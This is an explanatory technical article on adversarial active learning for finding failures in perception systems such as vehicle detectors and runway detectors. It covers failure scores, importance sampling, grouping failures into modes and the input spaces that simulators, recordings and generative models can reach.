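# Adversarial active learning for finding failures in perception systems before deployment

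## Why perception systems are searched for failures, and how the search loop works

A perception system is software, usually a neural network, that turns data from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) or other sensors into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". Self-driving cars, aircraft and robots act on those statements, so a wrong one can cause a crash even when everything downstream works properly. Adversarial active learning tests such a system before deployment. A search algorithm uses the results of earlier tests to choose inputs on which the system is more likely to fail, and engineers then retrain the system on the failures found. The word "adversarial" refers to the search algorithm, not a malicious attacker. The failures of interest are ones that fog, darkness or an odd camera angle could produce.

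### How testers normally score a perception system

For one camera image, a vehicle detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label ("car", "bus") and a confidence between 0 and 1. Testers score it on a held-out test set, meaning labelled images that played no part in training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, use a fairly typical recipe. They discard boxes with a confidence below 0.25 and compare the rest with the annotated vehicles. A match needs an intersection-over-union of at least 0.50, which is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. A matched box is a true positive (TP), a box with no vehicle behind it is a false positive (FP), and a vehicle without a box is a false negative (FN). The counts over all images then go into a single number:

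F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A detector that finds 80 vehicles out of 100 and adds 10 phantom ones gets 160/190, or about 0.84.

This number is only an average over whatever the test set contains. Li and colleagues ran three detectors on the same 7,481 street scenes, first unaltered and then with fog and darkness edited in. On the original images, YOLO11s scored 0.782, Faster R-CNN 0.734 and RT-DETR-L 0.699. At half-strength fog and the lowest light level, they scored 0.643, 0.663 and 0.667 respectively. Nobody could have predicted from the original scores that the order would reverse, or that YOLO11s, which had scored highest, would be the only detector to miss the study's requirement of 0.65.

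### What a random test misses

Fog is at least a condition that testers think of. Rare failures are harder, because a test set of ordinary size will probably not contain any. Monte Carlo testing means drawing inputs at random from the distribution expected in use and counting failures. Write f(x) = 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 if it passes. The estimated failure probability after n tests is then

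P ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ)

If a system fails on one input in 100,000, the probability that 10,000 independent random inputs reveal no failures is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905. A test with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but a loose one. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 300,000 inputs. Estimating the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10 million, because that error is approximately 1/√(nP), where n is the number of inputs and P is the failure rate.

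If a perception system fails on one frame in 100,000 and its camera runs at ten frames a second, it will fail on average once in just under three hours. This is only a rough guide, because neighbouring frames look alike and the failures would come in clumps. Still, it explains why *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, calls direct Monte Carlo both inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare. A larger random sample would fix this in principle, but somebody has to label each image or pay for each simulator run, and nearly all of that money goes on inputs that the system handles easily.

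### The loop, step by step

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera (*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, 2023). Their search covers the first five steps below.

1. **Choose an input.** The search moves within an input space, here just two numbers: the angle of the approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles).
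2. **Run the system.** A flight simulator renders the view for those two numbers and the network processes it. The network is the system under test, and it stays fixed during the search.
3. **Score the result.** A failure score measures how close the system came to failing, with a threshold beyond which it has failed. The runway study used the crudest possible score, 1 for a missed runway and 0 for a detected one.
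4. **Update the search.** The algorithm refits a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the failure score of untested inputs from the results so far. An acquisition rule, a formula that ranks candidate inputs, then picks the next test, and the cycle restarts at step 1 until the budget runs out.
5. **Collect the failures.** Each one is a counterexample, an input on which the system violates its specification.
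6. **Retrain.** Engineers add the failures, with correct labels, to the training data. They may also repair something else: an overview by the Stanford AI Lab describes failure examples more broadly as a way to understand flaws and fix them in the next version.
7. **Search again.** The retrained network is a new system under test.

The acquisition step in the runway study picked three inputs per round. One came from where the surrogate was most uncertain, one from the predicted border between passing and failing, and one from inside the predicted failure region (the set of inputs on which the system fails). The first two picks also favoured approaches that an aircraft would plausibly fly, though this preference faded as the search went on. After 333 rounds, or 999 tests, Moss and colleagues had found 571 failures. They calculate that random draws would have produced about 6. That figure relies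 on the method's own estimate of the failure probability, because the true one is unknown, but even if the estimate were ten times too low, random draws would have produced only about 60.

The weather experiment separates the benefit of choosing tests well from the benefit of having a surrogate at all. Li and colleagues wanted to know in which combinations of fog, low light and rain a detector meets its requirement. Nine levels of each give 729 combinations. They compared ten ways of choosing the next test, all feeding the same surrogate, over 190 runs on grids of this size. Their own rule reached a fixed standard of accuracy in every run, after 67.5 tests on average, while random choice reached it in only 58 runs before the limit of 128 tests. The choice of tests therefore matters, though the saving was far smaller than the hundredfold saving in the runway study. One likely reason is that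 failures were common here. The three detectors fell short on between 28% and 88% of all the weather settings in the study. Guided search helps most when random draws would almost never find a failure.

Step 7 is easy to skip, but some evidence suggests it shouldn't be. When Li and colleagues used one detector's map of passing and failing weather to predict another's, the share of wrong predictions rose from 0.95% to 34.5%. Those detectors were different networks, and a retrained detector presumably resembles the original more closely. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a technique that depends on such resemblance. Earlier, weaker versions of a learned system fail more often but in related ways, so their failures help predict where the final version will fail. Old results are therefore a reasonable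 place to start the next search, but they don't replace it.

### From a pile of failures to a failure rate

The runway detector failed in 57% of the tests, but this is not its failure rate, because the search went where the failures were. Importance sampling corrects for that. It draws inputs from a distribution q that favours failures and then weights each result by how much more or less often the input would occur in use. With p for the distribution expected in use, the formula is

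P ≈ (1/n) · Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · f(xᵢ)

Suppose fog occurs on 1% of drives, but testers make half of 1,000 tests foggy and see 20 failures, all in fog. Each foggy test has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0004. Without weighting, the estimate would be 20 / 1,000 = 0.02.

The weights also make failures in common conditions count for more. A clear-weather test has weight 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a single failure in clear weather would have added almost 0.002, five times the whole estimate. Testing common conditions too little in order to search rare ones can therefore make the estimate very unstable, and if q gives zero probability to some failing inputs that occur in use, reweighting cannot account for them.

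Moss and colleagues estimated the runway detector's failure probability at 0.0058. They applied the weights to the surrogate's predictions on a 500-by-500 grid, which took almost no computation, and did not use the 999 real results directly. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on the surrogate's. It also depends on p, for which they assumed approach angles clustered around 3 degrees, and they stress that flight data would give a more realistic estimate.

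### Two meanings of one name

In active learning, the algorithm chooses which inputs to have labelled or tested next. It may pick from a pool of existing unlabelled inputs, synthesise new ones, or decide on each input as it arrives. The runway search synthesises its inputs with a simulator, while a search through recorded driving footage would be pool-based. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Active Learning* that testing a finished network and retraining it on selected test data amounts to one round of active learning after training.

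Most papers with "adversarial active learning" in the title are about reducing the number of labels needed, rather than finding failures. In *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) selected images for human annotators that were near the decision boundary, the border in input space where the network's predicted class changes. Computing the exact distance to that border is intractable for a deep network, so they approximated it by the size of a small computed alteration that flips the prediction. Annotators labelled the images that needed the least alteration, and each label was applied to both the image and its altered copy. On handwritten digits, product photographs and sketches, this gave better accuracy than random selection for the same number of labels.

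*Variational Adversarial Active Learning* (2019) uses a different mechanism for the same purpose. One network compresses images into short codes, and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict from the code whether an image already has a label. The method sends images that look unlike the labelled ones to the annotator. It selects images without using the task the labels are meant for, so it cannot target the errors of a particular detector.

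The other meaning, which is the relevant one for testing, is active learning aimed at finding failures. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) use the term this way in *ATLAS-AL*. They study attacks on image classifiers, but the search problem carries over to testing. Their algorithm tries to recover the whole set of inputs that make a classifier fail, refitting its surrogate after each round. They argue that testing near the border of that set is enough to decide which inputs are safe, while an auditor also needs samples from the interior, which a border-seeking rule would rarely sample.

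Selecting the images a network is least certain about can miss serious failures. In a night scene that Li and colleagues reproduce, Faster R-CNN located a train accurately, with an intersection-over-union of 0.917, but labeled it "bus" with a confidence of 0.999. If the pool also held an image of a distant car, correctly labeled "car" with a confidence of 0.5, a rule that selects for uncertainty would send the car to the annotator and put the train at the bottom of the list. A vehicle that the detector misses entirely is an even harder case, because it has no box and therefore no confidence to rank. Ducoffe and Precioso warned that a network's output can be overconfident, and in their experiments choosing the least confident images sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

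This is why the failure score has to come from outside the network, either from annotations or from the simulator's record of what it placed in the scene. Some methods explicitly target confident errors. The surrogate's uncertainty is a separate quantity that measures how little the tests so far reveal about an untested input, and a failure search has good reason to favor inputs where it is high.

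### Where the method came from

The retraining half of the loop is at least three decades old. In *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, Sung and Poggio (1994) built a system that slid a window over an image and classified each patch as face or non-face. They noted that further training on the wrongly classified patches would correct the system's errors. Faces are easy to collect, but non-faces are harder because they include practically everything else. In *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, Rowley, Baluja and Kanade added their network's false detections to the training set as training went on, so they didn't have to choose non-faces by hand.

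The procedure became known as hard-negative mining. Researchers adopted it for pedestrian detection, and by the time of *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016), most successful object detectors used it in training. Its link with active learning goes back at least to Sung's *Learning and Example Selection for Object and Pattern Detection* (1996), which started from a formal theory of choosing the most useful next example and simplified it into this same "boot-strap" procedure to make it practical for detectors. Hard-negative mining has no model of where the errors lie. It runs the detector over the available images and keeps only the false alarms, so missed objects need separate treatment.

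Searching for failures in a simulator comes from the falsification of control software, such as cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance. Engineers write down a requirement, such as that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. An algorithm called the adversary then varies disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft, until a simulated run breaks the requirement. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The distinction also matters for perception systems, because an algorithm that is excellent at finding any failure may be useless for estimating the probability of failure.

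The surrogate and the acquisition rule draw heavily on structural reliability analysis, in which engineers estimate the chance that a structure fails under uncertain loads and each simulation takes a lot of computation. In *Active learning for structural reliability*, Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021) divide the field's methods into four interchangeable parts: a surrogate, an algorithm for estimating the failure probability, a "learning function" (their term for the acquisition rule) and a stopping criterion. They tested 39 combinations of these parts on 20 benchmark problems. The field's tools still perform well. In the 2026 weather experiment, a reliability analysis rule published in 2008 needed an average of 68.9 tests to map a detector's failures, compared with 67.5 for the new method.

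## What counts as a failure and as a failure mode

A failure search follows the failure score, and somebody has to decide what that score measures. Write s(x) for the score of input x, with higher values closer to failure, and τ for the threshold. The pass-or-fail function f(x) from the Monte Carlo formula is then 1 if s(x) > τ and 0 otherwise, and the failure region in the input space X is

F = {x ∈ X : s(x) > τ}

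F can be one patch or many scattered ones. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) uses "failure region" more narrowly, for failing inputs that cluster together, and distinguishes blocks, strips and isolated points. In ordinary programs, blocks and strips are reportedly more common than points. Perception failures would be easier to find if they had the same shapes, because a search that hits a block can find more failures by testing nearby inputs, which doesn't work for an isolated point.

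### Scores for a detector and for a vehicle

For a single object, a simple detector score is 1 minus the intersection-over-union (the overlap) of the true box and the best predicted box. The usual requirement is an overlap of at least 0.50, which makes the threshold τ 0.5. A predicted box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an overlap of exactly 0.50 and just passes. The score changes smoothly on both sides of that point, so a search can use it to move toward failures. Once the boxes no longer overlap, the score is 1 however far apart they are, so it no longer guides the search.

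Precision and recall describe a whole image or dataset:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

If a scene has four pedestrians and the detector returns three boxes, two of them correct, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1/2. On a single image, precision and recall change in large steps, so they guide a search poorly. They work better when each input is a condition that covers many images, like the weather settings Li and colleagues tested.

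A score for a whole vehicle can be as simple as the smallest distance to another road user during a simulated drive, with the sign reversed so that a higher score is worse. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) used time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, and counted anything under 0.1 seconds as a failure.

Many driving requirements involve timing. Engineers write these in signal temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually within 2 seconds". *Dynasto* (2026), a test generator for automated driving, uses such rules to identify valid failures. A requirement in this language also yields a number, its robustness, which is positive if the drive satisfies the requirement and negative if the drive violates it. The calculation turns "always" and "and" into minimums, and "eventually" and "or" into maximums. Take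 the rule that whenever a pedestrian is less than 20 metres ahead, the car slows to below 5 metres per second within 2 seconds. With p(t) for the pedestrian's distance and v(t) for the car's speed, the robustness is

r = min over t of max[ p(t) − 20, max over t′ from t to t+2 of (5 − v(t′)) ]

Suppose that at the worst moment the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, and the car's lowest speed over the next 2 seconds is 6 metres per second. The two terms are −5 and −1, so r = −1. The failure score is −r = 1, which is above the threshold of 0. The formula compares the two terms even though the first is in metres and the second in metres per second, so unless engineers rescale them sensibly, the choice of units will influence where the search goes.

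### Who supplies the right answer

The detector scores require correct answers for comparison, and a simulator's record of the scene is the easiest source. But if a lorry completely hides a car from the camera, the record still lists the car, and a detector that doesn't report it is marked as missing it. Testers therefore have to decide how much of an object must be visible before it counts.

Recorded footage needs human labels, and these can be quite incomplete. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four widely used datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Experts then checked a sample of images for objects that the labels lacked. The original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, both datasets of street scenes. The KITTI figure overstates the problem, since it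 includes areas that the dataset's makers had deliberately marked as "don't care", and many of the missing objects are small. If one counts only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the annotators largely agreed on, the number of missing boxes is 2.4% of the number of original boxes.

Labeling errors can make a detector's correct output count as a failure. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian and the detector draws a correct box around them, the scoring program counts the box as a false positive because it matches no label. Retraining on this false positive would teach the network to ignore a real person. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) also reports boxes in KITTI's pedestrian labels with no pedestrian inside, and a detector that correctly reports nothing there gets a false negative.

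Such errors can greatly change a detector's measured performance. Penquitt and colleagues scored the same networks against KITTI's original and new labels, using average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all confidence levels. The score of Grounding DINO, a detector that can take object names as text, rose from 29.2% to 39.4% with the new labels, probably because some of its false positives became true positives. The score of RT-DETR-L, which was trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5% to 27.3%.

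A failure search makes label errors a bigger problem because it selects images with bad scores, and a wrong label makes the score bad. Suppose that in 100,000 images, 1% have a label error that turns a correct answer into an apparent failure, while the detector really fails on 0.1%. A search that found every apparent failure would return about 1,100 images, and 1,000 of them would be false alarms. Penquitt and colleagues ranked Grounding DINO's false positives on KITTI by confidence and chose the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall. About 57% of the detections above it pointed to label errors, under a fairly lenient matching rule. Confident mistakes are what testers most want to find, so counterexamples from human-labelled data probably need to be rechecked before anyone retrains on them.

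Testers without labels can instead compare models and treat disagreement as a suspected failure. This misses errors the models share, such as overlooking the same pedestrian, and when the models disagree, the supposedly better one may be wrong. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a low-compute perception method with a reference that ran the detector on whole camera frames at higher resolution. Where the two led to different braking decisions, human annotations matched the low-compute method's decision in 61–72% of frames and the reference's in 21–33%. Shifting the image by a single pixel changed the reference's own decision in about 1% of frames.

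### Component failures and system failures

A missed pedestrian is a component failure because the detector violates its specification, while a collision is a system failure because the vehicle as a whole breaks a driving rule. A good enough detector would presumably prevent at least the collisions that perception errors cause.

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, tested this assumption by looking for crashes that need as little perception error as possible. Working without images, they altered the list of detected cars sent to the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Their algorithm could delete, move or rotate a car in a frame. They measured perception quality mainly with the nuScenes detection score, a common driving metric that combines average precision with the accuracy of each matched box's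 position, orientation and other properties.

The search started with a large error and shrank it. It first deleted one car from the detections for an entire simulated drive and checked whether the vehicle crashed. If so, it used repeated halving to find the shortest gap in the detections that still caused a crash. It then took random steps that restored some of the missing detections with small errors in position and angle, keeping a step only if the perception score rose and the vehicle still crashed.

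The search produced crashes for both planners and in all five driving scenarios. In a left turn across traffic, it ended with one missed detection out of 390, an average position error of 6 centimetres and a detection score of 0.98 out of 1. Most of the error patterns scored above the 99th percentile of the scores BEVFusion, a real detector, achieved on held-out driving data. Crashes were harder to produce in the scenario with another car ahead in the same lane, where the best detection score with a crash was 0.81 and almost a third of the detections were missing.

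The experiment doesn't show how often such errors would occur on the road. Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the vehicle software until 100 random draws of typical detector errors caused no crash in any scenario, but that result is still compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3%. Small random changes to the error patterns often removed the crash, which suggests that these failures occupy small, isolated pockets. The researchers say they cannot compute the total probability. The experiment therefore shows only that a crash is possible despite a good perception score.

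The converse case, a missed object that changes nothing, is much more common. Sadeghi and colleagues discarded every car whose deletion didn't lead to a collision. Cong and colleagues find out in advance where a miss would matter by adding an imaginary object to the scene, running the planner again and checking whether its action changes. With their braking controller, no added object changes the action once the vehicle is braking hard, so a detector could miss another car at that moment without affecting what the vehicle does.

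Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, tried to put numbers on this. For a missed object moving at constant speed, the braking needed to avoid a collision is

a = Δv² / [2(R − Δv·t)]

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a stationary car 50 metres ahead requires gentle braking of 1.1 metres per second squared. At 10 metres it requires 7.1, which is an emergency stop. Both misses cost the same in recall. Kaul and colleagues counted a missed object as critical from 4 metres per second squared, and a phantom object as critical if the braking it would cause adds up to a speed loss of 2.5 metres per second. Between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined fell below the thresholds.

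The harmless share may well be higher, because the researchers' filter for possible collisions ignores lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the "critical" missed cars were not in the vehicle's path. The matching rule also counts a car as missed if its detected centre is more than 2 metres from its true centre, even though a planner could probably cope with an error of 2.1 metres. The researchers did not run a planner, and they recommend using the numbers only for screening.

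A failure search that scores only the detector takes little compute but returns many harmless misses. Scoring the vehicle's behavior instead returns failures that matter, but only for the planner used in the search, so the failure region changes with the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that planner-based scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner.

As a compromise, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, gave a learned planner the true objects and then the detected ones, and measured how far its predicted distribution of future positions shifted. In scenes where this measure and the standard metrics disagreed, human judges preferred the planner-based ranking 79% of the time. This is decent evidence that the measure matches human intuition about danger, but not that it predicts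 crashes.

### When two failures are the same failure mode

After a search finds hundreds of failures, engineers want to know how many different problems they have. For a simple sensor, they can define the categories in advance, as *Reasoning with failures* (2020) does with "reading too high" and "reading too low". A detector can fail in far more ways. Broadly, a failure mode is a group of failures that share a describable condition or cause, and there are at least three ways to make this definition precise.

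- **Connected region:** two failures belong together if there is a path between them through the input space that never leaves F.
- **Statistical cluster:** two failures belong together if they lie close to each other in some numerical description of the tests.
- **Shared cause:** two failures belong together if the same defect produces both, so that one repair would remove both.

(Statisticians also use "mode" for a peak of a probability distribution. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) has something like this in mind when it describes failures as "multimodal".)

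Suppose glare from a low sun makes a detector miss pedestrians, and the search varies the time of day. Failures appear around 7 in the morning and 7 in the evening, with many hours of passes in between. Counting by cause gives one mode, but counting by clusters or connected regions gives two. If the search instead varies the sun's height above the horizon, the same detector's failures fill a single interval, and all three definitions give one mode.

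Conversely, one cluster can have two causes. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and found four clusters of failures that differed in weather and relative speed. The researchers concluded that the vision system was clearly a cause of the failures but not the only one. The failures in direct sunlight arose at the interface between perception and planning. If both parts have to go wrong together to produce a failure, repairing either might be enough. But if some failures in a cluster come from one defect and the rest from another, repairing one defect leaves the other failures in place. The two situations can't be told apart from the cluster alone.

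| Example | Connected regions | Clusters | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare, search varies the time of day | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Glare, search varies the sun's height | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two unrelated defects, both triggered by the same weather | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each definition has a practical problem. Photographs in a pool are separate points, so calling a group of them "connected" requires further assumptions. Even in a simulator, a finite number of tests can't rule out a thin strip of passes between two failures. Clusters depend on how the failures are described numerically, and often on how many clusters the user asks for. Causes matter most for repair, but to establish one, engineers have to change one thing and rerun the test. A cause can also be described in more or less detail, so "glare", "glare on wet roads" and "too few glare images in training" may all be correct.

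In published results too, the number of failure modes depends on how the errors are grouped as well as on the detectors. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three experts sorted the errors of several object detectors into 21 groups. On the same benchmark, the paper's own automated method produced 102 groups, and an older method, HiBug2, produced 3,666.

### Grouping failures automatically

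Most automated methods cluster failures and then try to describe what the members of each cluster have in common. Clustering the raw recordings usually works poorly because similar failures can look distinct in low-level data. *Dynasto* gives the example of two failures in which a car cuts in at slightly different sideways offsets, so it extracts higher-level events from each simulated drive before clustering. For images, a similar role is filled by an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image so that images with similar content get similar lists.

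Slice discovery is the task of finding groups of data, called slices, on which a model does badly. The examples in a slice share an attribute, such as "photos taken at night", that isn't known beforehand. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposed a three-step method for this task.

1. **Embed.** A network trained on pairs of images and text, such as CLIP, turns each image into an embedding. It can place phrases in the same space.
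2. **Slice.** A mixture model divides the images into groups. It uses the embedding z, the true label y and the model's prediction ŷ, and maximises

   Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

   where Sⱼ is slice j. With γ = 0 the groups depend only on the embeddings. A larger γ favours groups whose members also share the same kind of error.
3. **Describe.** The method averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class and returns the phrase that best matches the remainder.

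To test this, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems with known answers, using photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. In each, a subgroup was rare, had unreliable labels, or broke a correlation that a model might rely on. Domino found the subgroup in only 36% of the problems, though earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On the correlation problems with photographs, a crude baseline that sorted images by true and predicted label did better than Domino's mixture model. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give users "a false sense of security".

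Newer methods try to get closer to the causes of failures. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with networks that first predict concepts people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then use those concepts to predict the class. It finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, clusters the failures by the network's confidence in those concepts, and then changes one concept at a time to see which ones keep the failures in a cluster grouped together.

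One of their results shows how a familiar failure mode can hide a more specific one. Researchers have long known that some classifiers mistake land birds for water birds when the background is water. The classifier here correctly identified about 80% of land birds on water. One group of errors came from wrongly judging the bird to be "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Varying the backgrounds alone might not fix these errors. However, the method needs a network built around concepts, which standard object detectors are not.

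Zhang and colleagues designed GH-ESD for object detectors. A language model uses general knowledge and captions of the images to propose conditions in plain words, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then rates how well each object fits the condition, and the method keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. For example, it kept dumpsters that resemble trucks but rejected very distant cars, because errors on those cars showed no consistent trend.

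On the benchmark with the 21 expert groups, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2. Precision-at-10 is the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered group that belong to the matching expert group. The benchmark is somewhat easier than real testing because Zhang and colleagues replaced all errors outside the expert groups with correct answers. In practice, those errors would be mixed in with the rest.

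Scores from different papers are hard to compare, too. On the bird photographs, Zhang and colleagues list Domino with a precision-at-10 of 1.00, while Konforti and colleagues measured between 0.53 and 0.72. Konforti's team drew its validation images from the training set, where land birds on water are rare, which may explain much of the gap. If so, Domino did worst when it had few examples of the failure to group, which is the condition that matters most here. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistical analysis may miss a failure mode underrepresented in the evaluation data.

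## Which inputs the search can reach, and whether they occur in the world

A search never chooses from all possible camera images. It chooses settings θ from some set Θ, and a renderer, an image editor or a generative model g turns them into an input g(θ). (With a pool of recordings, θ is just the number of the recording.) The search can therefore find only the failures in

F ∩ g(Θ)

which is the part of the failure region F that g can produce. A failure outside it stays hidden however good the acquisition rule is. The opposite problem is that g may produce inputs that no sensor would ever record, and then engineers may spend weeks on a defect that never matters.

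| Input space | What the search varies | Source of the labels | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Every pixel value, slightly | The original image | Other objects, positions and weather |
| Pools of recordings | Which recording to test | Human annotators | Anything nobody has recorded |
| Altered sensor logs | Paths of other road users | The log, plus the positions the search chose | Conditions and objects missing from the log and the object library |
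| Simulator settings | Whatever the testers listed | The simulator's record of the scene | Settings nobody listed, effects nobody modelled |
| Generated images and video | Prompt, layout, random noise | The source image or the requested layout | Whatever the generator cannot produce or nobody requests |

### Pixels and recordings

Ducoffe and Precioso computed small alterations to images. A one-megapixel colour image has three million adjustable values, so the number of possible alterations is huge, but if each value changes only slightly, an empty street remains an empty street and the original label still applies. Such inputs seem unlikely to occur in use, because the alteration is specific to the network and ordinary sensor noise would have to produce a similar one by chance. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, argue that meaningful settings such as the positions of vehicles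 are better suited than pixels to finding the conditions under which a car might crash.

Recordings are realistic by definition, but they include only what happened while somebody was recording, so they often lack rare conditions. They also don't respond to the system under test. If the detector misses a car and the vehicle would have braked late, the next frame still shows the view from the original driver's path. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note that the inputs that cause failures can differ between tests on fixed recordings and tests in which the vehicle's actions change what it sees.

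### Moving the traffic in a recorded drive

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues) starts from a real lidar log and changes how other road users move. The algorithm picks a vehicle and alters its acceleration and curvature at each time step, within limits. A simple steering model turns these changes into a path. The algorithm then replaces that path with the nearest one from a set of physically possible paths that avoid both the other road users and the test vehicle's original path.

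To make the lidar data match the new traffic, the algorithm deletes the laser points that fell on the moved vehicle and fills the gap with simulated background. It then adds simulated points at the new position and removes the real points that the vehicle would now hide. The complete driving system runs on the edited data, and its planned path gets a high failure score if it leads to a collision, breaks lane rules, brakes harshly or strays far from what the human driver did. Wang and colleagues produced over 4,000 dangerous scenarios this way. In one, a bus takes a different path, and the test vehicle's planned path runs into a pedestrian crossing the road.

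This search can find failures caused by one road user hiding another, which a test that gives the planner everyone's true position could not. But the street and the weather still come from the log. The test vehicle's own path also stays fixed during the search, which saves computation but prevents the method from showing how an error grows once the vehicle has reacted to it.

### Writing a scene as a program

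Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes to a simulator. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run draws one scene from it. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used Scenic to test a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses hesitantly. Their program places the car and the pedestrian at fixed points and varies three numbers. The phrase "with startDelay (7, 15)" makes the pedestrian set off after 7 to 15 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. The pedestrian then walks 4 to 7 metres and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds. Programs can also contain constraints, and Scenic then draws only scenes that satisfy them.

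The VerifAI toolkit searches a space of scene settings for failures and stores each counterexample as a row in an "error table", with one column per setting. Some of its sampling methods use earlier results to choose the next scene, while others don't.

In a demonstration by Dreossi and colleagues, a disabled car and traffic cones blocked the road. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the test car was supposed to start changing lanes 15 metres from them. The search could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the disabled car, and the test car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network could not detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the test car started changing lanes too late and crashed.

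### When the cause is missing from the input space

The search found the orange car because someone had included colour in the settings. If the car had always been white, running more simulations would not have revealed the problem.

A search can't test inputs it can't produce, but it may still find a defect that those inputs would trigger, because one defect can have several triggers. A network that misses cones in front of an orange car might also miss them in front of an orange barrier or a sunset, so a search that varied only the sun might have found the same weakness. Testers can't count on this, though, and if the search finds no failures, they can't tell whether a defect triggered by inputs outside its reach would also have had a trigger within it.

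Adding more settings would let the search reach more inputs, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten values per setting, three settings have 1,000 combinations and ten settings have ten billion. A simulator also has settings only for effects that someone has modelled. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies, reports that participants described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce faithfully. They thought a simulator good enough for testing planning might be unsuitable for testing perception.

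### A new background around a real car

Generative models can vary things that nobody has modelled by hand. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) keep a photographed object and use a diffusion model to generate new surroundings for it. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Inpainting applies this process to only part of the image, in this case the surroundings.

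1. **Mask.** A segmentation network outlines the object of interest, such as a white car. Inverting the outline gives a mask of everything else.
2. **Prompt.** A text describes the new surroundings, for example fog, snow, night or a dust storm. A second text lists what to avoid, such as cartoons and low resolution.
3. **Paint.** Stable Diffusion fills the masked area step by step and leaves the object alone.
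4. **Steer.** At each step the algorithm computes the detector's loss L, which measures how wrong its labels and boxes are, and shifts the noise ε in the direction that increases the loss:

   ε_new = ε + α · (∂L/∂z_t) · (∂z_t/∂ε)

Here z_t is the partly denoised image in the model's internal code, and α is the step size. The researchers then run the detector on the finished image and measure its similarity to the original. For some failures, they also change the car's colour or the season, or turn the image into a short video, to see whether the failure persists.

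Step 4 needs the detector's gradients, so the method doesn't work on a system that testers can only run from the outside.

Of the generated images, 6.58% caused a failure. Low-contrast scenes with fog or rain tended to make the detector miss the car, and trees and signs often led it to report objects that weren't there. Zarei and colleagues did not compare this rate with the rate for unsteered images from the same prompts, so we don't know how many of the failures were due to steering. Asking for fog in the prompt may have been enough to cause them. They also had the language model GPT-4o explain each image from a map of the detector's attention. On car images without a failure, it usually suggested one anyway (its true negative rate was 17%).

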